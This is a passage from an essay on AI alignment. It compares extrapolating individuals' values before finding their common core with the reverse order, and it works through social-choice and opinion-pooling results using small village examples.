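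The argument works better for accuracy and competence than for honesty. A swindler needs to know the facts and needs other people to be honest with him, but he would do better with an AI that lied for him. Everyone can benefit from a general practice of honesty even if some people don't gain from their own AI's honesty. *Position* admits that honesty and lawfulness might not remain after extrapolation, and makes them constraints partly for that reason.

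### The case for starting from the core

The strongest argument for core-first is that people could recognise the result. Extrapolated values might repel the people they came from, and a Last Judge would struggle to tell moral progress from disaster. If an AI published a summary of what people value today, anyone could read it and say what it had left out. This would catch many mistakes in building the core, but not mistakes in the values themselves.

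This approach is also easier to build, because finding the common core of present values doesn't require predicting what people would think after maturing for fifty years. Goertzel thought in 2010 that researchers could already make a prototype with simple software agents whose goals and beliefs were written in formal logic. For real people, Goertzel and Pitt suggest asking questions and recording reactions to real and imaginary cases. They point to the New Zealand police, who in 2007 let the public help draft a new Policing Act on a wiki.

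Finding the common core first avoids the need to predict moral growth, but the AI still has to account for human error. To find people's present values, it has to separate what they want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to do this. The same behaviour fits both a person who wants something and pursues it imperfectly and one who wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. An AI therefore needs assumptions about human error before it can find a core, and those assumptions are part of what makes extrapolation hard.

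People do not consent to a set of values just because it is close to their own. In the example with people at 0, 0 and 9, the squared rule picks 3, which none of them chose. Consent is a good argument for the blended version and for negotiated norms, where people agree to the result. It applies to CAV only if the AI also asks people whether they accept its summary.

If the AI then idealises the core, people have agreed only to the core as it was before. They would also have to agree to the idealising, perhaps in the way that Arbital's two scientists could agree on a method for finding the electron's mass. But people could agree to extrapolate-first in the same way, so this kind of consent isn't unique to core-first.

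### Who reflects on behalf of a core?

To extrapolate Fred's values, an AI predicts what Fred would think. A core of values has no mind, so the AI has no one's reactions to predict. This is the main objection to idealising a core, and it applies to CAV only if someone adds that step.

Suppose nearly everyone agrees that children should be safe from harm and that parents should decide how to raise them. Both values go into the core, and they conflict when a parent hits a child. A person who held both values could think about the conflict by remembering her own childhood, imagining how her son feels, or noticing that she makes excuses for her brother that she wouldn't make for a stranger. She would probably come to care more about one of the values in this kind of case, or reinterpret one of them. The core contains none of the memories and feelings she would draw on, because nobody else shares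 them.

**The AI itself** could do part of the job. It could add the fact that hitting children harms their development and point out that the two values conflict. It could then use the CAV criteria to choose the more compact way to resolve the conflict, but compactness has nothing to do with whether parents should hit their children. If the core doesn't rank the two values, the AI has to use its own standard or one from its programmers.

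The best reply is that a core can contain standards for revising values. People who disagree about punishment might still agree that one should listen to those affected, avoid special pleading and give up a practice if its supposed benefits turn out not to exist. An AI could apply these rules without having a mind to consult. I expect they would settle many cases where an old practice rests on a factual mistake, but fewer where people know the facts and still weigh the child's safety against the parent's authority differently.

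**Extending trends** is another way to extrapolate values without modelling a mind. Someone asked Yudkowsky whether CEV would treat the volitions of living and historical people as data and look for trends to continue. He replied that he was thinking of a detailed model of each person's mind. One argument for his view is that a trend doesn't include the reasons for the change. If support for hitting children has fallen for a century, we can project that it will keep falling, but we could project a trend towards cruelty in the same way.

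Yudkowsky suggests extrapolating **"an idealized generic human"** for a different purpose, as a fallback the programmers could try if a living judge rejected the outcome of CEV. They might give this human a push towards altruism, or instead extrapolate an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people.

We could borrow this figure, give it the core values and ask what it would think. It would at least have sympathy and imagination to reflect with. But its answer would depend on how its designers built it. A generic human with strong sympathy for children might decide differently from one with a strong sense of family loyalty. The figure would be making the hard decisions, even though people had agreed only on the core values and not on the character who interprets them.

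**A group agent** has a better claim to speak for the people in it. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group, such as a court or a company, can have its own beliefs and goals and act on them. To do so, it can't just take a majority vote on each question. Suppose Ana, Ben and their neighbour Cara are deciding what to do about an old well.

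| | Is the well dirty? | Should the village close any dirty well? | Should the village close this well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent, but the majority's aren't. List and Pettit proved more generally that a rule can't guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it treats everyone alike and decides every question the same way, using only the votes on that question. The group has to let some answers override others. For example, it can take a provisional vote and, if the answers are inconsistent, discuss which one to give up.

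This looks a lot like reflection, and it doesn't need a mind separate from the members' minds. But neither humanity nor a list of shared values is organised this way, so somebody would have to set up the procedure. Ana, Ben and Cara would still do the thinking, and they would bring their own beliefs and reasons to the discussion, including all those that the core left out.

**An assembly** has the same feature and is the most practical of these options. Rawls gives the final judgment on his theory to "you and me", the actual people working it out. Goertzel and Pitt mention the Delphi method, in which anonymous experts submit their views, a facilitator summarises them and the experts respond in the next round. They suggest that an AI could act as facilitator and allow far more people to take part.

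Members of an assembly could try to use only the core, like judges who apply a constitution they didn't write, but they would then have little to go on in the hard cases. If they use everything they know and care about, they will do better, but the result will be what these particular people came to think after reflection, and a different assembly might have reached a different result. This is closer to extrapolating a sample of the population, with the core as an agenda or a limit on what they may decide, than to idealising the core in any strict sense.

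Every reflector on this list needs values from outside the core to resolve what the core leaves open, but core-first was supposed to leave those values out until people agreed on them. Core-first could still be useful, because the core could limit what the reflector does. But E is a different operation in the two orders. In extrapolate-first, E predicts a person's own reflection, while in core-first it has to include a choice of who reflects.

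### Thin cores and shared prejudice

Even if we solve that problem, the core might still contain too little. Yudkowsky makes a similar objection to programmers who want to give an AI a short list of moral principles. He imagines human values as a sum of 245 components, of which the programmers copy only the first ten. The AI then ignores the other 235 wherever they get in its way. For example, it might keep everyone safe but take away their liberty. A list of the values that everyone shares could have the same gaps, even though nobody chose to leave anything out.

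How serious this is depends on what the AI does with the core. If it tries to maximise the core, anything the core leaves out is at risk. If it uses the core as a set of limits and otherwise leaves people alone, a thin core mostly means that the AI does little. This is a much less frightening failure, though it would disappoint anyone who wanted help with the latent agreements that core-first misses.

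Goertzel gives a different reply in a comment under *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, where he reminds a reader that human goals and beliefs are all quite similar compared with the other sets that could exist. That is probably true, and it helps with gross failures, such as an AI turning the planet into paperclips, which almost no one wants. It helps less with disputes between people, because two people can agree about nearly everything and still fight a war over which of them should rule. CAV also avoids thinness by looking for the closest set of goals and beliefs instead of the overlap. It can always produce an answer to a disputed question, but that answer may be a view that nobody holds.

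The core might also contain too much. Goertzel and Pitt imagine a man named Bob Jones, who often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply wants to be a nonviolent person. CEV would leave the desire out because of what Bob aspires to be. CAV would leave it out because it is presumably uncommon and doesn't fit a compact summary of human values. If most people wanted to kill Martians, CAV would have much less reason to leave the desire out. CAV would also treat a rare moral insight, such as early opposition to slavery, much as it treats Bob's rare hatred.

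Prejudices are often widespread. *Position* cites surveys in which majorities reject homosexuality, in countries that together have well over two billion adults. It also cites UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, although only about 30% of adults believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. A worldwide core would probably approve of hitting children if it were based on what people do, but might not if it were based on what they say they believe. So how much prejudice a core contains depends partly on what kind of evidence the AI uses.

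Requiring everyone to agree offers some protection, because most people don't share prejudices against themselves. If gay people have to agree, hostility to them can't enter the core. An average has no such safeguard, so this objection is stronger against CAV than against a core that needs everyone's support. But opposition to the prejudice stays out too, as with slavery, so an AI that acts only on the core would leave an existing persecution in place.

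Rawls's method works better where people share an ideal that counts against the prejudice, such as the belief that all citizens are free and equal. In a society that doesn't believe in equality, the method provides less basis for rejecting the prejudice.

The fixed floor is a less certain remedy than *Position* suggests. Requiring accuracy would stop an AI from calling same-sex attraction a disease. But a government could announce a ban on same-sex relationships honestly and enforce it predictably without violating accuracy, competence or the rule of law in the paper's sense. *Position* says separately that an AI needn't carry out every lawful request and that unjust laws are a further problem, but judging this law unjust requires a value that isn't part of the floor.

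Goertzel suggests two modest improvements to CAV. First, the AI could use only the goals and beliefs that people show when they are reflective, which would exclude what they say in a rage. He admits that this falls far short of the reflection in CEV. Second, people could learn to think more carefully about their goals before the AI summarises them. He considers this a good idea. As he says, it leaves the definition of CAV unchanged, but it makes the whole process extrapolate-first, because living people do the extrapolating before the AI looks for what they have in common.

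## Extrapolating people together, or alternating the two steps

People who learn and argue together change one another's minds. CEV allows for this in the phrase "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky says the AI shouldn't extrapolate the person Ben would become if he made his decisions "alone in a padded cell", because Ben will live among other people. Including them makes the prediction more realistic and captures the social forces that make people nicer.

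Some aggregation therefore happens during extrapolation. If Ben comes to care about the river's wildlife because his neighbour Cara keeps talking about it, his extrapolated values include some of hers before the AI starts looking for agreement. Yudkowsky would let the AI leave out influences that people wouldn't want it to extrapolate, such as the most appealing trash-talk TV show. He thinks social interaction is probably too complicated to predict exactly, but no more complicated than a single person's volition.

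### One society or many?

People debating CEV on forums have read this part of CEV in two ways. On one reading, the AI extrapolates each person together with their social life, then merges the results. Ben's extrapolation contains a simulated Ana who argues with him, but the AI takes only Ben's values from it. Ana gets her own extrapolation with a simulated Ben. One argument for this reading is that two AIs, each serving one person's extrapolated volition, would probably bargain if they met, and a good group volition should look much like the result.

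On the other reading, the AI extrapolates a single society and takes everyone's values from the same predicted history. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about letting tourists camp by the river, and whoever speaks first at the village meeting persuades the other. If the AI extrapolates them separately, Ben might speak first in Ana's extrapolation and Ana might speak first in Ben's. Each would then adopt the other's old view, and they would still disagree. In a single society they would end up agreeing, but their shared view would depend on who spoke first.

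Yudkowsky defines coherence as agreement between individual volitions, which fits both readings, since the members of an extrapolated society still have their own values. But he also says that the AI seeks "a population volition" and that he pictures it extrapolating people's minds and their interaction, which favours the single society. In the notation used earlier, the order is still C(E(values)), but E now applies to everybody at once, so each person's idealised values can depend on everyone's starting values. The AI would also predict a range of histories, so it should notice that the answer about the tourists depends on who speaks.

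Even extrapolating one person may involve some combining, since the AI has to reconcile the many people Fred could become before it can say what he wants.

### Why start with a collective process?

Yudkowsky objected to starting with individual wishes because people could never combine them to change the programmers' rules, whereas a collective process could later give way to an individual one. He called this a "one-way hatch".

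One of his examples is infants. The idea that a baby should grow into an adult human comes from its genes and its parents, not from its own psychology at six months. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's own mind might turn it into a kind of super-infant, and under an individual process its parents would have no say. A collective process would let humanity decide whether to allow that transformation. It could also decide whether chimpanzees should count as citizens.

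A libertarian reader objected that the collective process could coerce people. Yudkowsky replied that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to start with a collective process. But he isn't sure it is, and he wants to keep both options open. If people could go from an individual process to a collective one but not back, he would start with the individual one.

But individuals can make agreements. If everyone's extrapolated self wanted to pool their decisions, and the starting rules allowed it, they could create a collective process. The programmers could even let people change the starting rules by unanimous consent, which would make it possible to switch between individual and collective extrapolation in either direction.

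Switching from an individual process to a collective one would still be harder than the reverse. If everyone had to agree, one hermit could block the switch, and a baby can't agree to anything. Yudkowsky worries that demanding too much agreement would leave people stuck with the programmers' first attempt, and unanimity would be the extreme case. Leaving a collective process isn't guaranteed either, because the people who control it might not want to give it up. His argument therefore shows that a collective process is probably easier to correct, but not that an individual one can never become collective. It also doesn't settle whether the AI should extrapolate before finding the common core, since a collective process could begin with a core of present values.

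### Looking for agreement before the main work

An AI could save effort by roughly checking for agreement before it extrapolates anyone in detail. Yudkowsky suggests that many fine details of a person's mind may predictably fail to cohere with the rest of humanity, and so may not affect the result. For example, people would presumably still disagree about pizza toppings after extrapolation, so the AI needn't work out which one each person would prefer. If people want only "emergency first aid" from CEV, he thinks even very crude models of them might predict parts of the answer correctly.

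This differs from core-first because the AI screens for agreement it expects in the future, not agreement people have now. Ana and Ben back different sites for the well, so neither site is in the core of their present proposals. With a rough forecast, the AI would still keep the question open, since people who want clean water will probably back whichever site has it.

The main risk is that crude models may be worst at predicting unusual ideas. In a slave-owning society, such a model might treat one citizen's opposition to slavery as a personal quirk and discard it, even though everyone would share it after reflection. Keeping a useless detail only wastes computing time, so the AI should discard a detail only when it is very confident that the detail is useless. It should also keep the original model in case it needs to go back.

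Yudkowsky would also accept a rule under which the AI extrapolates far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to cohere, so that the search for agreement determines how far it goes. One way to follow this rule is to extrapolate a little, check for agreement and continue if there isn't enough. But an AI that stopped at the first agreement would build the dam, because Ana and Ben support it before any extrapolation. Yudkowsky also requires that the agreement not conflict with vetoes from people's long-distance volitions, so the AI has to look beyond the point where it finds agreement.

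### Averaging until people agree

In a fuller kind of alternation, the AI would show people the agreement it had found so far, predict how they would respond, and look for agreement again. This avoids core-first's problem of finding someone to reflect on behalf of the core, because the people whose values went into the provisional core do the reflecting, with all the memories and reasons that the core leaves out.

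The statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of repeated exchange in 1974. *On Reaching a Consensus Using Degroot's Iterative Pooling* explains the model's premise that experts who know one another's opinions and respect one another's skill will probably adjust their own opinions, and can keep doing so indefinitely.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the dam will raise the river, while Ben thinks the chance is 0.3. In each round, both replace their opinion with a weighted average of the two opinions. Ana gives her own opinion a weight of 0.8 and Ben's 0.2, while Ben gives his own 0.6 and Ana's 0.4.

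| Round | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.780 | 0.540 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.713 | 0.674 | 0.038 |
| Eventually | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |

The gap shrinks by 60% each round. If Ana starts at p and gives Ben weight a, and Ben starts at q and gives Ana weight b, they settle at (bp + aq)/(a + b). Here that is (0.36 + 0.06)/0.6 = 0.7. Ana's starting opinion counts twice as much as Ben's, because he gives her twice as much weight as she gives him.

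People don't always converge. If Ana and Ben each gave the other all the weight, they would swap opinions forever. *DeGroot model*, an interactive demonstration, shows that giving some weight to one's own opinion can prevent this. In a larger population, two groups that ignored each other could settle on different numbers.

The philosopher Lehrer and the mathematician Wagner developed a theory of rational consensus from a similar model and applied it to ethics and politics as well as science. They defend averaging for people who have finished discussing a question and still disagree. If Ana thinks Ben's judgment deserves some weight but keeps her opinion at exactly 0.9, she is acting as if his judgment deserves none. After one round of averaging they still disagree and respect each other, so by the same reasoning they should average again.

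The first step of this argument is more convincing than the later ones. After one round, Ana's 0.78 and Ben's 0.54 each partly reflect the other's opinion. Unless one of them has learned something new, another round risks counting the same evidence again. They could also leave the question open until somebody finds out more about dams.

The result may also be false. The dam will certainly raise the river, so 0.7 is less accurate than Ana's original 0.9. With factual beliefs, we can at least study when a procedure leads to the truth. Gierasimczuk and Skafte, in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Merge*, study this for agents who revise their beliefs separately and then merge them, when the information spread among them is true and complete. For disagreements about values there may be no fact to find, which makes a compromise between people who respect each other easier to defend.

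But it also makes it less clear what the weights mean. If a weight measures how much someone cares about the river's wildlife compared with farming, Ben's might move towards Ana's because she has shown him something he had missed, which would make his volition clearer. It might also move because he likes her and wants to settle the matter, which would be a concession. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and an AI that treats both as extrapolation would mistake the concession for what Ben really wants.

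### Merging and revising whole positions

People often want a combination of things, which a single number can't represent. In *Conciliation through Iterated Belief Merging*, Gauwin, Konieczny and Marquis study a procedure for positions written in logic. A merging rule finds a position for the group, each person revises their own in light of it, and the process repeats until nothing changes. The model is mainly about beliefs, but they also discuss applying it to preferences.

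In their example, three professors are deciding what kind of colleague to hire. Professor A doesn't want a teacher, but would accept a good researcher, a good manager or someone who is both. Professor B wants either a pure researcher or a pure teacher. Professor C wants someone who is good at research, teaching and management.

For each candidate and professor, the merging rule counts how many of the three skills would have to change before the professor would accept the candidate. It then picks the candidates whose largest count across the professors is smallest. These are the candidates with exactly two of the skills, since no professor would need more than one change to accept them.

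In the "credulous" version of the procedure, each professor accepts the group's result and keeps whichever of the remaining candidates are closest to their own position. A keeps only the researcher-manager, whom she accepted from the start. B and C are equally far from all three candidates, so they keep all of them. The next merge leaves only the researcher-manager, so everyone agrees. A has effectively made the choice, because only her original position was closer to one of the three candidates than to the others.

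In the "sceptical" version, each professor gives priority to their own position and uses the group's result only to narrow it. With the same professors and merging rule, A ends up wanting the researcher-manager, B the pure researcher and C someone with all three skills, so their positions are more definite but they still disagree.

Gauwin and colleagues prove that the sceptical process always stops, but that it can never create a consensus that wasn't there at the start. The credulous process can create one, but it can also leave people in separate camps. They prove that the credulous process stops for some merging rules and conjecture that it stops for the others. It stopped in every case they tested, including all those with up to three people and three yes-or-no questions.

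Gauwin and colleagues also find that repeated merging usually loses a property that a good merging rule should have. If two groups would each accept an option, the combined group should accept it too. With repeated merging it may not, because how people revise their positions depends on who else is in the group. For an AI serving humanity, this means the process could lead each half of the population to favour a policy but lead the whole population to reject it. They conclude that repetition doesn't produce better merging rules, and suggest that merging and negotiation may be different things.

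### Influence, sequence and stopping

Alternation lets people respond to one another before the AI settles on a goal, and it can expose misunderstandings early. In the averaging example, Ben thinks after one round that the dam will probably raise the river, which gives him a reason to stop supporting it. But the outcome can also depend on features of the process that have little to do with anyone's reasons.

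People can gain influence by being stubborn. Suppose a slave owner gives no weight to anyone else's view of slavery, while everyone else gives his view a little. In DeGroot's model, everyone eventually adopts the owner's view, and giving it a smaller weight only slows this down. *Belief Revision Games*, by Schwind, Inoue and colleagues, calls its own model of communicating agents a "zero-player" game. A simulated society would be similar, since the people in it couldn't step outside it to object to how influence worked.

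The best reply is that the AI should idealise the weights too. It could estimate how much weight each person would give the slave owner if they knew more about him and how he came to have so much influence. This would help, but the AI would have to partly extrapolate individuals before letting them influence one another.

Order matters whenever people update one at a time. Gardiner, in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, imagines Anna, who thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a cinema is showing *The Hobbit*. She moves halfway towards the opinion of each equally reliable friend she talks to. If she meets a friend at 0.1 and then one at 0.9, she ends up at 0.6. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends up at 0.4. Later opinions count for more because she has averaged them fewer times.

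If Ana and Ben take turns instead of updating together, the result again depends on the order. With the weights used above, they settle at about 0.67 if Ana always updates first and about 0.76 if Ben does.

Anna could avoid this by averaging all the opinions at once, which gives 0.5. She could get the same result by giving her own view more weight after each consultation. Gardiner objects that Anna would then also need to know whom her friends had consulted, and whether any of them had consulted the same people. Her own judgment could end up with almost no weight among the opinions of strangers. An AI could keep such records much more easily than Anna could, but this wouldn't remove every effect of order, because what a person learns early can change how they understand what they hear later.

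**When the AI stops** can also decide the result. Suppose the village will build a flood wall only if Ana and Ben both think the river has at least a 0.6 chance of rising. If the AI stops after one round, Ben is at 0.54 and the village doesn't build the wall. If it stops after two rounds, he is at 0.636 and the village builds it. Waiting until nobody changes their mind is less arbitrary, but real people may never reach that point. An AI that keeps going until everyone agrees may also give stubborn people more time to wear others down.

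The AI can partly deal with all this by trying many sequences, stopping points and plausible patterns of influence, and acting only on conclusions that hold in nearly all of them. CEV is supposed to treat unpredictable results this way in general. The flood wall might fail this test, but the decision not to build the dam is more likely to pass. If Ana and Ben settle at 0.7, Ben opposes the dam. If Ana defers to Ben so much that they settle at 0.4, they both expect the dam to lower the river, and Ana opposes it instead.

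## When the order changes the result

Many of these effects come from people influencing one another. But order can matter even if Ana and Ben never speak, because when the AI combines their views, it discards information it may need to extrapolate them. Whether the AI needs that information depends on whether extrapolation leads people to learn a fact, draw conclusions from what they already accept, or come to care about different things.

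### Learning a fact

Suppose Ana thinks the chance that the river will flood this spring is 0.8, and Ben thinks it is 0.2. An engineer then reports deep snow in the hills, which is four times as likely in years when the river floods as in years when it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, both multiply their odds of a flood by four. Ana's odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of about 0.94. Ben's rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5.

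| How the AI combines their opinions | Update, then combine | Combine, then update |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain averaging | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With plain averaging, the order matters because averaging first gives more weight to whoever predicted the evidence better. Suppose deep snow has a 0.8 chance in a flood year and a 0.2 chance otherwise. Before the report, Ana would have put the chance of deep snow at 0.68 and Ben at 0.32. Weighting their updated chances of a flood by these numbers gives 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80, the same result as averaging first. Averaging afterwards weights them equally and gives 0.72. If the village builds a flood wall whenever the chance of a flood is above 0.6, it builds the wall in either order. If the threshold is 0.75, it builds the wall only if it averages first.

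Geometric pooling removes the gap. For two people with equal weight, it multiplies their odds and takes the square root. The pooled odds are √(4 × 1/4) = 1, or even odds, before the report and √(16 × 1) = 4, a probability of 0.80, after it. In general, if person i has odds oᵢ and weight wᵢ, the pooled odds are o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × …. Multiplying everyone's odds by L multiplies the pooled odds by L^(w₁ + w₂ + …), which equals L when the weights add up to 1.

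Statisticians call a rule "externally Bayesian" if it gives the same answer in both orders. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) credits the term to Madansky's 1964 work. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that, under certain technical conditions, geometric pooling with weights that sum to 1 is the only such rule. The property also covers evidence that leaves people unsure what they saw, but *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity* (Wagner, 2010) showed that this requires describing the evidence by how much it multiplies people's odds, rather than by the probability they end up with.

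All of this assumes that everyone reads the evidence the same way. Suppose Ben distrusts the engineer and ignores the report. Ana moves to 16 to 1, Ben stays at 1 to 4, and geometric pooling gives odds of √(16 × 1/4) = 2, or a probability of 0.67. If the AI pools first, it has a single opinion at even odds and two ways to read the report. Ana's reading takes the pooled opinion to 0.80, and Ben's leaves it at 0.50. The AI could also get 0.67 by combining the two readings, but only if it has kept a record of how each person reads evidence.

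The numbers are the same if Ben trusts the engineer but never hears the report. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits Dietrich and List with separating information that everyone shares from information that only one person receives. For private information, they favour multiplying people's odds without taking a root. Ana's news then counts in full, since 16 × 1/4 = 4, or 0.80. But if both hear the report, this rule counts it twice and gives 16 to 1. Geometric weights have to add up to 1 for shared news and be 1 each for private news, so no choice of weights works for both. This is awkward for extrapolation because people lack different facts. If Ana has already seen the snow, for example, the AI has to tell only Ben.

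### What geometric pooling costs

Geometric pooling can also lose an agreement that people already have. Suppose the river might burst its north bank, its south bank or neither.

| | North bank | South bank | No flood |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Plain average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Geometric pool | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

Ana and Ben agree that the chance of a flood is 0.5, but the geometric pool, which is supposed to find common ground, puts it at 0.44. If the AI had asked them only whether there would be a flood, it would have got 0.5. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a general result that no formula can avoid this problem and also be externally Bayesian. It also cites a reply from Lindley and from Genest and Zidek that a pooled opinion isn't any individual's, so it needn't behave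 like one. That may be fair for a panel of experts, but it is less reassuring if an AI is going to act on the pooled opinion as though it were a single agent's.

Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that the order should sometimes matter. Alice thinks there is a 0.9 chance of no disease outbreak and a 0.1 chance of a mild one. Bob is certain of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes certain it is mild, while Bob remains certain it is severe. Someone who sees only these new opinions might average them and put the chance of a mild outbreak at 0.5. But Alice had thought an outbreak unlikely, so her opinion should now count for less. Averaging the original opinions before updating on the outbreak gives hers less weight automatically and puts the chance of a mild outbreak at about 0.09.

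Yang therefore requires the two orders to agree only when the experts gave the same probabilities to everything the news rules out, because the news then reveals nothing about who forecasts better. Plain averaging meets this weaker requirement. Yang proves that if the orders must always agree, and the group must also follow its members whenever they all agree on which option is better or all become more optimistic about one, the only possible rule is to copy one person's beliefs. Geometric pooling avoids this result because it does not always follow the group's members, as in the flood example.

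*Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for averaging. Updating before averaging gives the same result as updating afterward if the news concerns a "common ground" to which everyone gives the same probability. In the paper's example, three people all think there is a 0.7 chance that an ageing population is straining healthcare and pensions, but they disagree about whether the country needs new immigration policies. When they learn that the strain is real, the group's probability that new policies are needed becomes 0.67 in either order. If they instead learn that new policies are needed, a claim to which they had given probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the group's probability that ageing is causing strain becomes 0.83 if they update first and 0.82 if they average first.

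The two orders give results that differ only a tiny amount under that condition, but the condition excludes much of what extrapolation is for, because an AI would mostly tell people about things they disagree on, such as the effects of a dam.

Yang's argument does not favour core-first. Averaging first keeps track of who predicted badly, but an AI that extrapolates first can keep the same record because it has models of everyone's original beliefs. Also, in a decision about what to do, a poor forecast is a reason to trust someone less only about facts, so Ben's mistake about the dam is no reason to care less about his field.

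### Repairing inconsistent beliefs

Extrapolation also involves removing contradictions, which raises the same question of order. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Pettigrew (2017) considers two influenza experts whose probabilities don't add up to 1. Amira gives 0.5 to a pandemic in 2019 and 0.1 to no pandemic. Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6. We could repair each expert's numbers by adding the same amount to both, which would change Amira's to 0.7 and 0.3, or by multiplying both by the same factor, which would change hers to 0.83 and 0.17.

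If the experts count equally, the probability of a pandemic comes out as follows.

| Repair | Combination | Repair first | Combine first |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Add equally | Plain average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Scale up | Plain average | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Add equally | Geometric pool | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Scale up | Geometric pool | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The two orders give the same result when the repair matches the way of combining. Each kind of repair picks the consistent numbers closest to the original ones, but under a different measure of distance. Pettigrew proves that, within a large family of such measures, only the additive repair gives the same result before or after averaging, and only the proportional repair does so for geometric pooling. He doesn't think this shows which pair to use, but it means that a good argument for averaging is also an argument for the additive repair.

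He also considers doing both at once by choosing the consistent numbers that are closest on average to everyone's. This is much like CAV's search for a nearby consistent set. It avoids having to choose an order but still requires a measure of distance.

### Reasoning from what people accept

The vote about the old well showed that majorities can contradict themselves even if no individual does. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) uses a court case from legal scholarship that shows why this matters for the order of the two steps. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant breached it (q).

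| | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If each judge draws a conclusion and the court counts the conclusions, the defendant goes free. If the court counts votes on p and q and then draws the conclusion, the defendant is liable. According to *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017), the difference is whether the inference takes place at the individual or the collective level. Drawing a conclusion is a small piece of extrapolation, so the first procedure corresponds to extrapolate-first and the second to core-first.

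Core-first can even lead to something that everyone rejects. In another case from List and Pettit, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. Each will support this only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these claims, so every claim has a two-thirds majority, but all three vote against the proposal. An AI that reasoned from the majority's premises would give up the pay rise even though all three voted against doing so.

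Voting on the conclusions also has a drawback, since the group may be unable to explain its decisions. List and Pettit describe a party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, both by majority vote. In September, it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. If it takes another vote, it may end up with three policies that can't all be carried out. An AI that acts for a population over many years would face this problem constantly, so it can't simply take a vote on each conclusion either.

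It isn't clear how often such conflicts arise. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that they may not be a significant concern in practice, and cites conditions that List found under which their probability approaches 1 or 0. For example, suppose that in a very large population 60% of people accept p and, independently, 60% accept q. About 36% then accept both, so a conflict is almost certain. If the figures are 80%, about 64% accept both and there is no conflict. Conflicts are more likely in longer arguments. If 90% of people accept each of ten independent premises, only about 35% accept all ten. An AI that reasons at length from majority views could therefore reach conclusions that most people reject, even if most people accept every premise it uses.

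If the core contains only what everyone accepts and extrapolation is purely deductive, core-first reaches only conclusions that extrapolate-first also reaches. Anything that follows from the shared premises also follows from each person's own beliefs, so nobody who reasons correctly will reject it. Core-first may still miss some agreements. If Ana accepts only p and Ben accepts only q, both can deduce "p or q", but core-first can't reach it because neither premise is in the core.

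Ben withdraws his support for the dam when he learns what it does, so the dam example doesn't fit this pattern. Deduction only adds conclusions, but learning a fact can also remove them. The values everyone shares are therefore sure to survive extrapolation only if nobody would change their mind about them.

### Changing what people value

Suppose the village can use a meadow for a festival or a footpath. We score each person's view of each option, and assume for now that Ana's and Ben's scores are on the same scale. The AI picks the option with the higher average score.

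| | Festival | Footpath |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ana | 9 | 4 |
| Ben | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4 |

At present, the festival wins. Some changes affect the average the same way they affect each person. If everyone learns that the festival will raise money for the school and adds 2 to its value, the average also rises by 2, so the AI can make the change before or after averaging with the same result. The same is true if everyone's numbers double.

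Now suppose people decide on reflection that their strongest wants matter less than they had thought, so that each number becomes its square root. Ana's numbers become 3 and 2, and Ben's become 0 and 2. The festival now averages 1.5 and the footpath 2, so the footpath wins. If the AI had averaged first and then taken square roots, it would have got 2.12 for the festival and 2 for the footpath, and the festival would have won.

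A better method of extrapolating the average wouldn't solve this. Imagine another village where both people value the festival at 4.5 and the footpath at 4. The averages are the same as in Ana and Ben's village, but after the same reflection the festival still wins there. An AI that has kept only the averages can't tell the villages apart, so it will give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for at least one of them by the standard of extrapolate-first. The flood example has the same problem, since an average of 0.5 could also come from two people who both say 0.5 and would both move to 0.80. In general, core-first can match extrapolate-first only if extrapolate-first always gives the same result for populations with the same core.

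The two orders also give different results when only one person's values are rescaled. If Ben comes to care twice as much about both options, the footpath's average rises to 6 and it wins. But multiplying the original averages by any positive number leaves the festival ahead. Ana might also notice that a festival would trample the wildflowers, find that she now cares about them, and lower the festival's value from 9 to 3. An AI with only the averages couldn't tell that Ana was open to this argument.

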